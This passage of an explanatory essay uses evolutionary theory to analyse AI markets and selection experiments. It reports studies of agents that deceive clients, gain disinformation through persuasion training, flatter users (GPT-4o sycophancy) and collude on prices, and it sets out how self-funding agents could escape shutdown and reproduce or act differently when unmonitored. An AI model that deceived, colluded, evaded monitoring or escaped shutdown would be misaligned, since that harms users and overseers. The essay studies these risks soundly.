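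Coding is the best test so far, because the AI laboratories entered that market with great success. Menlo Ventures estimates that spending on the laboratories' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year. Spending on other companies' coding tools grew 2.9-fold, to $10 billion, but their share of the market fell from more than three-quarters to less than a third. Menlo Ventures presents this as evidence that independent companies can grow alongside the laboratories, and for now they can. If the market stopped growing, though, any further loss of share would reduce their sales.

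A supplier can also refuse to sell. In June 2025 Anthropic gave the coding start-up Windsurf only a few days' notice before cutting off most of its direct access to Claude models. News reports said that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. The purchase fell through, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and another start-up bought what remained of the company. Tools that work with several developers' models, such as Cline and Roo Code, are less vulnerable to a cutoff, and tools that can fall back on an open-weight model are even less vulnerable.

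The largest firms depend on one another too. Anthropic sells Claude through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, but in November 2026 it launched applications that compete with both companies' products, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. Neither side can easily cut off the other, so both are in a better position than Windsurf.

### Firms that reshape their own market

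When a beaver builds a dam, it creates a pond, and it and its descendants then live in conditions that favour beavers suited to ponds. Biologists call this niche construction. AI developers do the same when they create a new use for AI and later have to compete to serve it.

The Lotka–Volterra equations treat the carrying capacities K₁ and K₂ as fixed, but competitors in AI have raised theirs, and agents are a clear example. Menlo Ventures reports that agent use on OpenRouter tripled in the week after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and that agents now account for 80% of the tokens processed there. Customers who used to compare how well models answered questions now also have to compare how well they work unattended, and later models, including Anthropic's own, have to meet that standard. About 55% of business spending on AI was also new money that did not come out of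 existing budgets for software or staff.

Just as other species can use a beaver's pond, rivals can use some of what an AI developer builds. In 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to other software, and OpenAI and Google later adopted it. A shared standard makes it easier to replace one model with another. A developer can also make switching harder, for example by storing years of a customer's notes in a form that no other assistant can read. Companies outside the industry can also change the conditions in which AI systems compete. Rike and Buchanan report that United Airlines, eBay and others have moved to block AI agents.

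Niche construction complicates the comparison with dog breeding. Boudry and Friederich expect people to breed the AI systems they want, but a large AI developer, unlike a dog, can change what people want through its advertising, its default settings and the habits its products create. If most people learn what to expect from an assistant by using one company's assistant, their later choice of that assistant is weaker evidence that it suits them.

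### Many products, one point of failure

Hundreds of AI products can be built on only a few models, so a flaw in one model could affect many products at once. Farmers face a similar risk when they depend on a single crop variety. In the 1840s much of Ireland relied on one variety of potato, and a single disease destroyed most of the crop.

Suppose ten products each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If they run on ten unrelated models, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is one in 10²⁰. If they all run on one model and fail only when it does, the chance is one in a hundred. In both cases an average of one product fails every ten days, and no company could tell from its own records which case it was in. But customers whose product fails can switch to another in the first case and not in the second.

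A second supplier helps only if its product fails at different times than the first supplier's. Demirer and colleagues found that when people use several models for one kind of work, the models often come from the same developer and may share faults. Open-weight models offer partial protection. In late 2025 at least ten companies were selling access to each of 14 such models. Customers could keep using a model if one seller's computers failed, but a flaw in the weights would affect every seller at once.

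Models from different developers may also be similar to one another. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) notes that leading models learn from largely the same text, have similar designs and go through similar training in how to behave. It cites early evidence that AI shopping agents make more uniform choices than people do and concentrate their purchases on a few typical products. It also cites evidence that updating a model can shift those purchases substantially. A hotel could lose many of its bookings overnight because a developer updated one model, even if guests' opinions of the hotel stayed the same.

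## Which traits competition among AI systems selects for

If a handful of models do the shopping for millions of people, the traits that made those models popular will affect what those people buy. Several research groups have tested which traits win by making language models compete for money, customers or points. Their results are easy to confuse because competition can change AI systems in different ways. Selection changes a population because some agents leave more copies than others, even if no individual agent changes. Training changes a model's weights so that it produces more of whatever won before. An agent can also rewrite its own instructions after seeing how it did.

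In the Price equation, copying some agents more than others belongs to the selection term. Training and rewriting belong to the transmission term, because they make a system differ from its earlier version. To stop a bad trait that selection is spreading, people have to change which agents they copy. If training is producing the trait, the developer has to change what the training rewards.

### A market for arithmetic

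The arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues is the cleanest test of selection so far. In each round, all twenty agents had to multiply the same two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents were fined 500 units for a wrong answer but could write as much as they liked for free. In the other, they weren't fined for errors but paid 1 unit for every token they produced. The researchers ran each market ten times, with 25 rounds per run.

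The agents had no information about the payments or the risk of bankruptcy and no memory of earlier rounds, so they couldn't plan for the market they were in. The model that reworded prompts for new agents had no information about the payments either.

The two markets were about equally harsh at first. Agents initially got 37% of their answers right and used about 310 tokens each. At those rates, an average agent lost about 215 units a round under the fines and 209 under the token charge, so it would go bankrupt in its fifth round in either market.

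After 25 rounds, agents in the market with fines got 94% of answers right and used 443 tokens on average. Agents in the market that charged for tokens got 10% right and used 160 tokens. Every run with fines ended with higher accuracy than every run with token charges. The prompts show why. One late prompt from the market with fines included "Double-check your calculations", while one from the market with token charges included "You are a silent calculator".

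The token charge also eliminated most of the variety among the agents. In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder. The leading lineage made up 93% of the final agents on average, compared with 47% in the market with fines. If buyers in the market with the token charge later began to care about errors, they would have to rebuild accuracy from the descendants of one terse prompt. The average agent was still spending 160 units to earn 100 when the runs ended, so selection would have continued through more bankruptcies.

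### Correlated traits

Accuracy fell in that market because it was tied to token use, which affected survival, not because anyone paid agents to be wrong. Language models find it hard to multiply five-digit numbers in one step and do better when they write out the working, which takes tokens. Among the 1,751 agents, average token use and average accuracy had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation was 0.78 in the version without payments, so selection had not created it.

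Accuracy and token use are thus correlated traits, and Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold worked out the standard mathematics for such traits in 1983. Applied to this case, it reads:

Δa = Gₐₐβₐ + Gₐₜβₜ

Here Δa is the change in average accuracy over one generation. βₐ is the effect of extra accuracy on an agent's fitness if its token use stays the same, and βₜ is the effect of extra token use if its accuracy stays the same. Gₐₐ is the heritable variance in accuracy, and Gₐₜ is the heritable covariance of accuracy and token use.

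The token charge did not penalize errors, so direct selection on accuracy (βₐ) was zero. Extra tokens reduced fitness, so direct selection on token use (βₜ) was negative. Because the heritable covariance between accuracy and token use (Gₐₜ) was positive, selection against token use also lowered accuracy. To prevent this, buyers would have to reward accuracy enough for the gain from direct selection, Gₐₐβₐ, to outweigh the loss from selection against token use, Gₐₜβₜ.

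The covariance depends on the task and on the agents' tools. An agent with a calculator could answer correctly in a few tokens, so charging for tokens would do little harm to accuracy. Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and one kind of problem, and they chose a link between traits that they already knew about. Unknown links are more worrying. For example, Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code made it behave badly on unrelated subjects.

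Müller, Steels and Szathmáry fear a similar link between intelligence and the ability to escape human control. The arithmetic market supports the mechanism in their argument, since selection on one trait also changed another that nobody was paying for, but it provides no evidence about this particular link.

### What changed without selection

In the version without payments, success had no effect on survival, but accuracy rose from 38% to 67% and token use rose from 310 to 383. The model that reworded the prompts likely caused this, perhaps by tending to add instructions to be careful and thorough. The rise could also be due to chance, since it was not significant with ten runs and a correction for twelve statistical tests.

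Accuracy rose 57 points in the market with fines, but measured against the version without payments, selection added only 27. That estimate may be too low, because the version without payments replaced two agents a round and the market with fines replaced fewer than one, so rewording had more chances to change the prompts in the version without payments. Under the token charge, accuracy fell 27 points from its starting level but ended 57 points below the version without payments, so the fall alone understates the effect of selection.

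The same problem would arise outside the laboratory. Developers often ask a language model to improve an agent's instructions, and the agent then picks up that model's habits whether or not customers like them. Someone who saw these habits spread through the industry could easily mistake them for traits the market had rewarded.

### Cooperation passed down through generations

An earlier experiment on cooperation, Vallinder and Hughes's *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), had no such comparison. Its 12 agents played a donor game. In each round, one agent in a pair could give some of its money to the other, which received twice that amount. All the agents grow richer if they all give, but each does better still by keeping its money while the others give.

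Agents never met the same partner twice, so they could not return a favour directly. A donor could see how generous its partner had been in the previous round, and how generous that partner's previous partner had been in the round before that. After 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. Each run lasted ten generations, and there were five runs with each of three models from 2024.

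Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents grew more cooperative in three of the five runs. The first generation gave away between 50% and 54% of its money on average in those runs, and 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that there is a threshold below which cooperation doesn't develop, though five runs are too few to establish one. GPT-4o agents gave less over the generations in every run. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents became more cooperative in several runs but then lost those gains.

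In another version of the experiment, donors could pay to take money away from a stingy partner. Claude's agents ended up richer, although they punished in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini's agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up poorer.

Theorists have worked out when helping can last among strangers who judge each other by reputation. In the simplest model, it can resist agents that take without giving if:

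qb > c

This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with c as the cost to the donor and b as the benefit to the recipient, but q, the probability that the donor knows the recipient's reputation, replaces relatedness. When the benefit is twice the cost, q has to be above one half. Information also mattered in the experiment. When donors could see only their partner's last donation, cooperation increased less among Claude's agents and not at all among Gemini's.

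It is less clear how much of the change came from selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The way each model revises strategies could therefore have caused much of the trend. Selection probably contributed too, because the more generous agents were more likely to survive in six generations of Claude's best run, compared with two of GPT-4o's. Repeating the experiment with survivors chosen at random would show how much selection contributed.

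### Training models to win over an audience

Training can spread a harmful trait without any agent going bankrupt. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, who compared two versions of each message. One method trained the models on the versions that most of the audience preferred, and a second also trained them to predict the audience's comments on each version. The researchers told the models to stay truthful throughout.

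The trained models became slightly more persuasive. After training with the audience's comments, Llama's sales pitches won about 56% of comparisons with the untrained model's. Real people preferred the trained model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, also 56%.

El and Zou looked at five kinds of harmful content in two models and found an increase after training in nine of the ten combinations. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell from 7.8% to between 5.5% and 6.6%, depending on the training method. GPT-4o, which checked the messages, found disinformation in 1.7% of Qwen's social media posts before training and 4.8% afterwards, or about 17 and 49 posts out of 1,024. One such post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

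Some of the increases are weaker than they sound. Llama's reported 14% rise in deceptive marketing was from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more in a thousand. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times, and in two checks it found the same rate before and after training. Qwen's false product claims rose by up to 57%, from 0.9% to 1.4% of pitches, but its pitches hardly won any more often.

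The results also depended on how El and Zou described the audience. When they gave its members only demographic details such as age and income, instead of life stories, false product claims and populist rhetoric still increased on average, but election disinformation did not, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

El and Zou's experiment also lacked a control without selection. It compared trained models with untrained ones, so some of the change may have come from the training itself rather than the audience's preferences. Training on randomly chosen messages would have separated the two. The experiment is still good evidence that training on approval can make a model less truthful, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the audience.

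### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

An agent can change its behavior by revising its own instructions, without training or a population of rivals to copy. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents competed for contracts in 50 invented situations. Each bidder had a private profile listing its true abilities, costs and deadlines. GPT-4o played both the client, who saw only what the bidders claimed, and an auditor who knew the truth. After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its instructions once.

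That single revision raised GPT-5's share of contracts from 6% to 48% and Qwen3-Max's from 8% to 44%. Deception increased much less because it was already common. Before the revision, the six models had made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions, even with no permission to deceive. Afterwards, they did so in 90% to 98%. The agents seem mainly to have become better at winning with a strategy they were already using, although they also spread their false claims over more of the conversation.

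Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy. Their experiment could not establish this, because it had only one revision and no population that a rare alternative could invade. The client also could not check claims, and a bidder that failed to deliver lost no future business. In most real contract markets, clients can ask for references and sue.

The researchers also steered some agents towards honest strategies. Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract under this guidance, but this doesn't clearly show that honesty can compete, because an agent can evidently adopt an honest manner without being honest. The auditor counted more than five false claims per session from Gemini, compared with just under four for agents without guidance, though the false claims appeared in a smaller share of Gemini's turns.

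These agents knew when their bids were deceptive. When Ying and colleagues asked agents without guidance to assess their own bids, the agents identified every deception that the auditor had found. The silent agents in the arithmetic market, by contrast, had no strategy. They gave wrong answers because agents that wrote less survived longer. Monitoring for signs of scheming might therefore catch the deceptive bids, but it would miss the wrong answers in the arithmetic market.

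### How tests shape what models inherit

Developers test models before release and build on the ones that do well, so the tests also act as selection. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) explores the effects of this selection in simulated populations of models. Each model has a set of "beliefs", and each belief has one score for how good it looks on an alignment test and another for its true value to the world. A belief is deceptive if it looks good but does harm.

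If both numbers follow bell curves centred on zero, the share of deceptive beliefs at the start is:

R = 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

Here ρ is the correlation between how a belief looks and what it is worth. A quarter of beliefs are deceptive when ρ is 0, one in six when it is 0.5, and about one in ten when it is 0.8.

Selection copies the models with the best test scores. When test scores had no correlation with true value, the share of deceptive beliefs, which look good but do harm, rose from 25% to about 35%, because selection kept beliefs that looked good whether or not they were harmful. With a perfect correlation, the share was zero from the start because no belief could look good and do harm. Selection on test scores therefore improves true value only as far as the two are correlated.

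In another version, Eicher drew 10% of beliefs from a deceptive group, and 32% of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive. Some beliefs from the harmless groups also counted as deceptive because they looked good but had a negative value, so the starting share was above 10% and the increase was smaller than these figures suggest.

Eicher also tried several remedies. Evaluators who got better at spotting harmful beliefs reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but the models' test scores fell too. Changing the test questions over time did not help by itself and slightly lowered the models' true value. Combining both remedies and letting beliefs mutate cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points without lowering scores. Eicher did not test these changes in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three were necessary. The beliefs are abstract numbers that nobody has matched to a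 real model, so the simulation is more useful for showing how a test can mislead than for predicting how often it will.

Competition might also favour systems that understand the world accurately, since a system that confuses different things will make mistakes. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, works out when this holds. The lowest average error that a model can reach when it predicts the next token is:

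L = H(Y | C, W) + I(Y; W | C, X)

Y is the next token, C is the text before it, W is the true state of the world and X is the part of that state that the model's internal description keeps. The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the model had all the relevant information. The second is the extra error from treating different states as the same. It is zero if the model merges only states whose differences never matter for its tasks.

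Suppose two medicines have the same effects except during pregnancy. A model that only has to answer questions about men can treat the two medicines as one without making errors. If distinguishing them makes the model more complicated, pressure for simplicity will favour treating them as one. Selection therefore favours accuracy only about what the tasks test.

Dalla Riva tested selection on populations of very small language models trained on computer code. Each model inherited the proportion of bracketed code in its training material. Selection favoured models that predicted code with matched brackets better than code with scrambled brackets. Over 25 generations, the average proportion of bracketed code rose from 47% to 89%. The models received no labels marking which code was correct, so selection had produced a training mix that taught them the difference indirectly.

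Dalla Riva warns that the theory fits laboratory populations better than commercial markets, because it assumes stable tasks and a success rate that doesn't depend on which other models are present. A system can also have an accurate picture of the world and still be dishonest, as the bidding agents were when they made claims they could tell were false.

### GPT-4o

OpenAI's GPT-4o is the best-known commercial example of users' approval changing a model for the worse. Willison (2025) counts five major updates to the ChatGPT version in the year after the model's release in May 2024. The update of 25 April 2025 made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI acknowledges in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

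The sycophancy came from training, where OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the new reward weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before releasing the ChatGPT update, OpenAI gave the old and new versions to different groups of users, and the results favoured the new one. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that OpenAI released it because of the users' ratings, although some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly "off". The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* adds that OpenAI had no test for excessive friendliness. Users' approval therefore favoured flattery twice, first in training, when it changed the model's weights, and again when OpenAI chose which version to release.

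Users also helped to reverse the change. Many complained publicly, and OpenAI began to restore an earlier version after three days. This was only a partial remedy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced further changes to training and system prompts to reduce sycophancy, which suggests that the earlier version was sycophantic too. According to The Decoder's first report, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), OpenAI thought it had given too much weight to immediate approval and too little to users' satisfaction over time.

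Some users had become very attached to GPT-4o and protested when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025. The company soon brought it back for paying customers, but removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026. The campaign to save it was still going eight months later, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. In October, one supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights as an archive, without the training data or methods.

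Making GPT-4o's weights public would change who controls the model's reproduction. OpenAI controls it now, and is also withdrawing the model from software developers, with a final shutdown due on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). With the weights, a small group of devoted users could keep the model in use and make new models from it, even if few other people wanted them.

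The campaign is about more than flattery. The supporter who made the proposal praised GPT-4o's ability to follow jokes and tone of voice in a live video conversation. Warmth and flattery may be correlated traits, so training a model against flattery could also remove some of the warmth that people miss, but nobody seems to have measured this in GPT-4o. Its retirement shows that users' devotion can fail to save a model when the developer controls the only copies.

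### What buyers reward

The market with fines worked because every answer was checked. Real buyers check only some of what they pay for, but the arithmetic results allow a rough estimate of how much checking is enough. Suppose a market charges agents 1 unit per token and fines them 500 units for each error a buyer catches. A careful agent gets 94% of answers right with 443 tokens, and a terse one gets 10% right with 160, so the careful agent spends 283 units more on tokens. If buyers check a share q of the answers, the terse agent pays on average 500 × 0.84 × q, or 420q, more in fines.

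The careful agent therefore does better only if buyers check more than about 67% of the answers. If the fine were 5,000 units, checking 7% would be enough. Heavy penalties can make up for rare checks, which is one reason to make AI companies liable for harm that customers seldom discover. But the calculation assumes that agents can't tell when a buyer is checking. An agent that could tell would give terse answers whenever it wasn't being checked.

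Which traits competition favours also depends on when, if ever, people can check the claims made to them. El and Zou's audience chose a sales pitch before anyone received the product, and the client in the bidding experiment chose a contractor before any work began, so both could reward only claims. A customer who orders a silicone watch case and receives a plastic one can return it and avoid the seller next time, so competition in repeated sales may favour honest pitches, but a reader who sees an inflated death toll on social media will probably never find out that it was wrong. El and Zou expect that real users, who have outside knowledge, might punish fabrications that their simulated audience accepted.

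Flattery is a harder case, because users can see it and many like it. Better information would not help much if people give a thumbs-up to an answer they will regret acting on. A developer could give more weight to later judgments, for example by asking people after a month whether the advice worked. That would take longer and produce fewer ratings, so a company in a hurry to release its next model would be tempted to rely on the immediate ratings.

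Buyers can sometimes get a good trait they can't see if it is correlated with one they can. In the arithmetic experiment, longer answers were usually more accurate, so buyers who paid for length would have got more accurate answers too. They would lose this benefit if the correlation broke. For example, a model trained to look thorough could learn to write long, plausible working that leads to a wrong answer, and buyers who judged by length would still pay for it.

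## AI agents that must earn their own running costs

People or companies decide which commercial AI systems to keep and copy. An agent that paid for its own computing and funded its own copies would not depend on their decisions. The number of copies would depend on the agents' income, much as an animal population depends on food, so these agents would be the AI systems most like organisms. Miller and Drexler hoped to build such programs in the 1980s. Such agents would also be an obvious route to the ecosystem scenario, in which nobody controls reproduction.

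### When a population of agents would grow

An agent can buy copies of itself with whatever it earns beyond its running costs. The average number of copies it leaves is therefore:

n = (e − c)L/k

Here e is the agent's daily earnings, c is its daily running cost, L is the average number of days before someone shuts it down, and k is the cost of starting a copy. The population grows only if n is greater than 1. Epidemiologists apply the same rule to the number of people each patient infects.

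Suppose an agent earns $12 a day, costs $10 a day to run and needs $40 to start a copy. If people shut down such agents after 15 days on average, each one saves $30, enough for 0.75 of a copy, and the population dies out. If the agents last 25 days on average, each one saves $50, enough for 1.25 copies, and the population grows.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) expresses the threshold as two conditions. An agent's expected income must at least cover its costs, and new copies must appear faster than people remove existing ones. For example, if each agent funds 5% of a copy per day and people remove 4% of agents per day, so that agents last 25 days on average, the population grows by about 1% a day and doubles in about ten weeks.

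The formula somewhat underestimates how long agents must last, because an agent shut down on day 19 has saved $38 and bought nothing. If each agent loses its savings when it is shut down, and the risk of shutdown is the same every day, agents have to last about 29 days on average rather than 20 for the population to grow. Agents that shared one wallet would lose less, but Qu and colleagues point out that a developer with access to that wallet could stop them all from reproducing by withdrawing the money.

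Luck also matters, because a few early shutdowns can end an agent's line. Even at an average of 1.25 copies per agent, a single agent's descendants would die out about four times in five under the simplest assumptions. With ten founders, the chance that all ten lines die out is about 11%. Repeated escapes would probably succeed eventually, even though any single escaped agent would probably fail.

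If an agent costs more than it earns, no lifetime is long enough. When the surplus is small, a modest fall in costs makes a large difference. If the agent's computing cost $8 a day instead of $10, its surplus would double and it would need to last only half as long. Its income might then fall too, since its copies and other agents with the same lower costs would compete for the same customers.

### AI agents in charge of a business

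Several companies have let AI agents run small businesses to test whether they can make money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop that Anthropic set up in its San Francisco office with Andon Labs, an AI safety company. At first an older Claude model ran the shop at a loss, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes for much less than they cost.

Newer models did better in the second phase. They had better tools, including one that showed what the shop had paid for each item, and instructions to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Loss-making weeks became rare, but people still had to deliver goods, stack shelves and get the agents out of bad deals. The agents were ready to sign a contract for onions, for example, until an employee told them that US law forbids such contracts.

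Anthropic suspects that many of the mistakes came from training the models to be helpful, which made them do business like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, requiring agents to pay their own running costs would select against some of that generosity.

Andon Labs has since put AI agents in charge of larger businesses, with worse results. Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini, has managed a café in Stockholm since April 2026, while human baristas do the physical work. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported in May that the café had made $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Some of that money paid for setting up the café, but Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and sometimes failed to order bread in time.

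In November, customers made fewer than ten purchases at the café on most days, and on many of those days Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*). On those days, the café would have had no surplus even without paying for coffee, rent or wages.

Another agent, Luna, manages a shop in San Francisco. It dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of the policy it had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). This shop also loses money, although its staff are content, according to Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes an earlier AI-run vending machine that went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated it into giving away all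 its stock.

A shop or café needs people to do the physical work, but in a more recent test Andon Labs gave three leading models the means to run businesses without human help, including bank accounts, web hosting and a way to take payments. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, although it sold nothing.

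The test lasted just over three days, and many sound businesses lose money for longer than that. The rules also banned unsolicited sales messages. An agent that spent nothing would have won, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model could earn its running costs. Still, even the newest models in the test could not quickly turn a bank account and $1,000 into a profit.

AI agents do much better in simulations. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test from Andon Labs in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year and must deal with problems such as dishonest suppliers. In a version where three models competed, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That is at most about $31 a day. Unlike a new business, however, the agent doesn't have to find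 customers, because the simulation supplies them.

The models in that test could email each other under pseudonyms and began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon broke the agreement by selling below it, but still did not finish first. Nobody had selected these agents over generations for collusion or for breaking agreements, so selection on income could act on both traits from the start.

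### Agents that hold their own money

Some projects have made agents responsible for their own running costs. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) set up six agents on several companies' models, with a starting balance of $600. Each use of a model reduced the balance, and running out of money counted as death. The underlying software included an instruction not to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources. The researchers later removed that instruction and told the agents that they were artificial life.

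The agents became more active, but none earned enough to keep going before its money ran out. From May 2026, the researchers funded them with an allowance of $15 a day. On day 85, a stranger bought one agent's collection of essays for $5, the project's first income from work nobody had assigned.

A lack of instructions to survive therefore does not fully explain why the agents struggled to earn a living. Masumori and colleagues found them much better at solving a problem they were given than at finding one they could support themselves by solving. Many websites also block agents by requiring a phone number or a test that only people are supposed to pass. People had to create accounts for the agents and repair failures.

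The agent that sold the essays, sami, reported on its blog, samiopenlife, that it had spent $2,370 and earned $50 in 79 days. That is $30 a day in costs and about 63 cents a day in income, so its income would have to rise about 47-fold to break even. The $50 is hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that the later $5 was the first independent income, but either way sami earned a tiny fraction of its costs.

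Agents in an earlier project, Spore.fun, also reproduced. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) studied the project after its launch in December 2024. Each agent issued a cryptocurrency token, promoted it on social media and paid for computing out of the proceeds. The software made copies of an agent, with small random changes, if its token reached a total value of $500,000, and shut the agent down if the token failed to do so within a set period, such as 14 days.

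The original agent had two offspring. Those two had six between them, the six had four, and the four had one, which had none. The average number of offspring per agent was 2 in the first generation, 3 in the second, about 0.7 in the third and 0.25 in the fourth. By May 2025 only the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

These agents varied, inherited traits and reproduced at different rates, so they come close to meeting Lewontin's conditions outside a laboratory. But their money came from speculators who hoped the tokens would rise in price, and it stopped coming as quickly as it had started. Hu and Rong found that public excitement could matter more to an agent's early prospects than anything in its code. Automated traders bought up new tokens the moment they appeared, and the developers twice rewrote the launch procedure to protect the agents. That adaptation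 was therefore the work of people rather than selection. The developers also kept a switch that could shut down any agent.

Developers of newer projects have promised more than they have shown. In February 2026 a developer who uses the name Sigil advertised Automaton as an AI agent that could improve and copy itself without a human operator, with the slogan "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, explains that the program monitors its wallet, cuts its spending when money is short and stops when the wallet is empty. This does not explain how an agent would earn enough to keep running. Two months later, Qu and colleagues wrote that no fully self-sustaining agent existed yet, partly because covering costs was difficult.

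Another platform, build or die, is more explicit about income. Its *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups* claims that many of the platform's agents earn money by selling services to people and other agents. An agent that earns $1 a day but costs $10 a day to run would fit that description, yet it would shut down once its deposit ran out. Qu and colleagues mention a similar claim from someone who said their agent wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They call for tests that measure income and costs together.

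### Why copying is not enough

In tests that Müller and colleagues cite, AI models have copied themselves to other machines, but a copy also needs somewhere to run, an income and enough time to pay for copies of its own. The evidence on running costs is fairly good. One developer said an agent on its model costs about $1 an hour to run, or $24 a day if the agent never stops. That figure and sami's $30 a day suggest that the $10 in the example is low for a busy agent today.

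An agent must also pay for its failed attempts. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which a leading agent completed 2.5% of freelance projects to an acceptable standard. At that rate, it would pay for an average of 40 attempts to earn one fee. Models have improved greatly since then, but an agent that succeeds half the time still pays for two attempts per fee.

Starting a copy probably costs more than $40. Copying files is cheap, but the new agent has to pay for computing until it finds customers. If the copy needed $600, the amount the OpenLife agents started with, a parent with a surplus of $2 a day would have to last 300 days to fund it. Funding it in 25 days would take a surplus of $24 a day.

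A copy also needs hosting. If it rents access to a commercial model, the company that owns the model can cut it off. If it runs on its own copy of a large model's weights, it would have to rent or take over powerful computers. Qu and colleagues point out that some computing services already accept cryptocurrency, so an agent would not always need a bank account. They also argue that controls by cloud companies and governments would make self-funding agents rarer but not rule them out.

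The biggest unknown is how long an agent would last if people were trying to shut it down. Nobody was trying to shut down sami, yet it reported that all five of its ways of earning money failed within 40 days. One failed because a website suspended its account without giving a reason. An agent that lost its income this way could run on its savings for a while, but it could not fund copies for long.

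Shutdown may also be temporary. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, imagine agents on a public blockchain that outlive their owners and go feral. An agent that ran out of money would lie dormant until someone topped up its wallet, then start again.

### Crime and survival in a simulated world

If agents had to earn their running costs, the threshold would also affect how they behaved. A widely reported simulation seemed to show that they would turn to crime. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* describes Emergence World, a virtual world built by Emergence AI with more than 40 locations and live real-world news and weather.

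The company ran the simulation five times, for up to 15 days each. Four runs each used a single developer's models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI, and the fifth used a mixture. Each run had ten agents with different roles, according to Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026). The rules forbade theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, according to Euronews (2026). Agents had to earn energy through their actions, and could die if they ran out of it or if the others voted for their death at a council meeting.

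Fortune (2026) reports that the Claude world remained largely stable and had no crime, while agents in the Grok world committed 183 crimes and were all dead within four days. The researchers told Live Science that agents turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities, but that explanation fits the Grok world poorly because it collapsed so quickly.

Each world was run only once, so chance could also explain some of the differences. In the donor game described earlier, populations of the same Claude model became more cooperative in some runs and not in others. Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society* likens the project to letting AI models play SimCity, a game about running a city. Models trained on many stories about lawless towns may imitate them when placed in a game with police and arson.

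Even if the results are reliable, they do not show that crime helps agents survive, because the Grok agents committed many crimes and soon died out, while the Claude agents committed none and did well. Under the reported rules, agents could die but not reproduce, so the simulation tested survival under scarcity rather than natural selection.

Agents that reproduce could still profit from crime. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent seeking steady income may earn more from illegal work than from legal work, although good alignment training would make it less likely to do illegal work. Crime also gives more people a reason to shut the agent down, so its effect on reproduction depends on how fast those people act.

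Suppose the honest agent from the first example, with a surplus of $2 a day, lasts 15 days and leaves an average of 0.75 copies. A fraudulent agent makes a surplus of $6 a day but lasts only 8 days, because its victims complain. It leaves an average of 1.2 copies, so fraud spreads while honest agents die out. If people shut down fraudulent agents after 6 days instead, they leave only 0.9 copies each and die out too.

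## Whether people can keep control of selection

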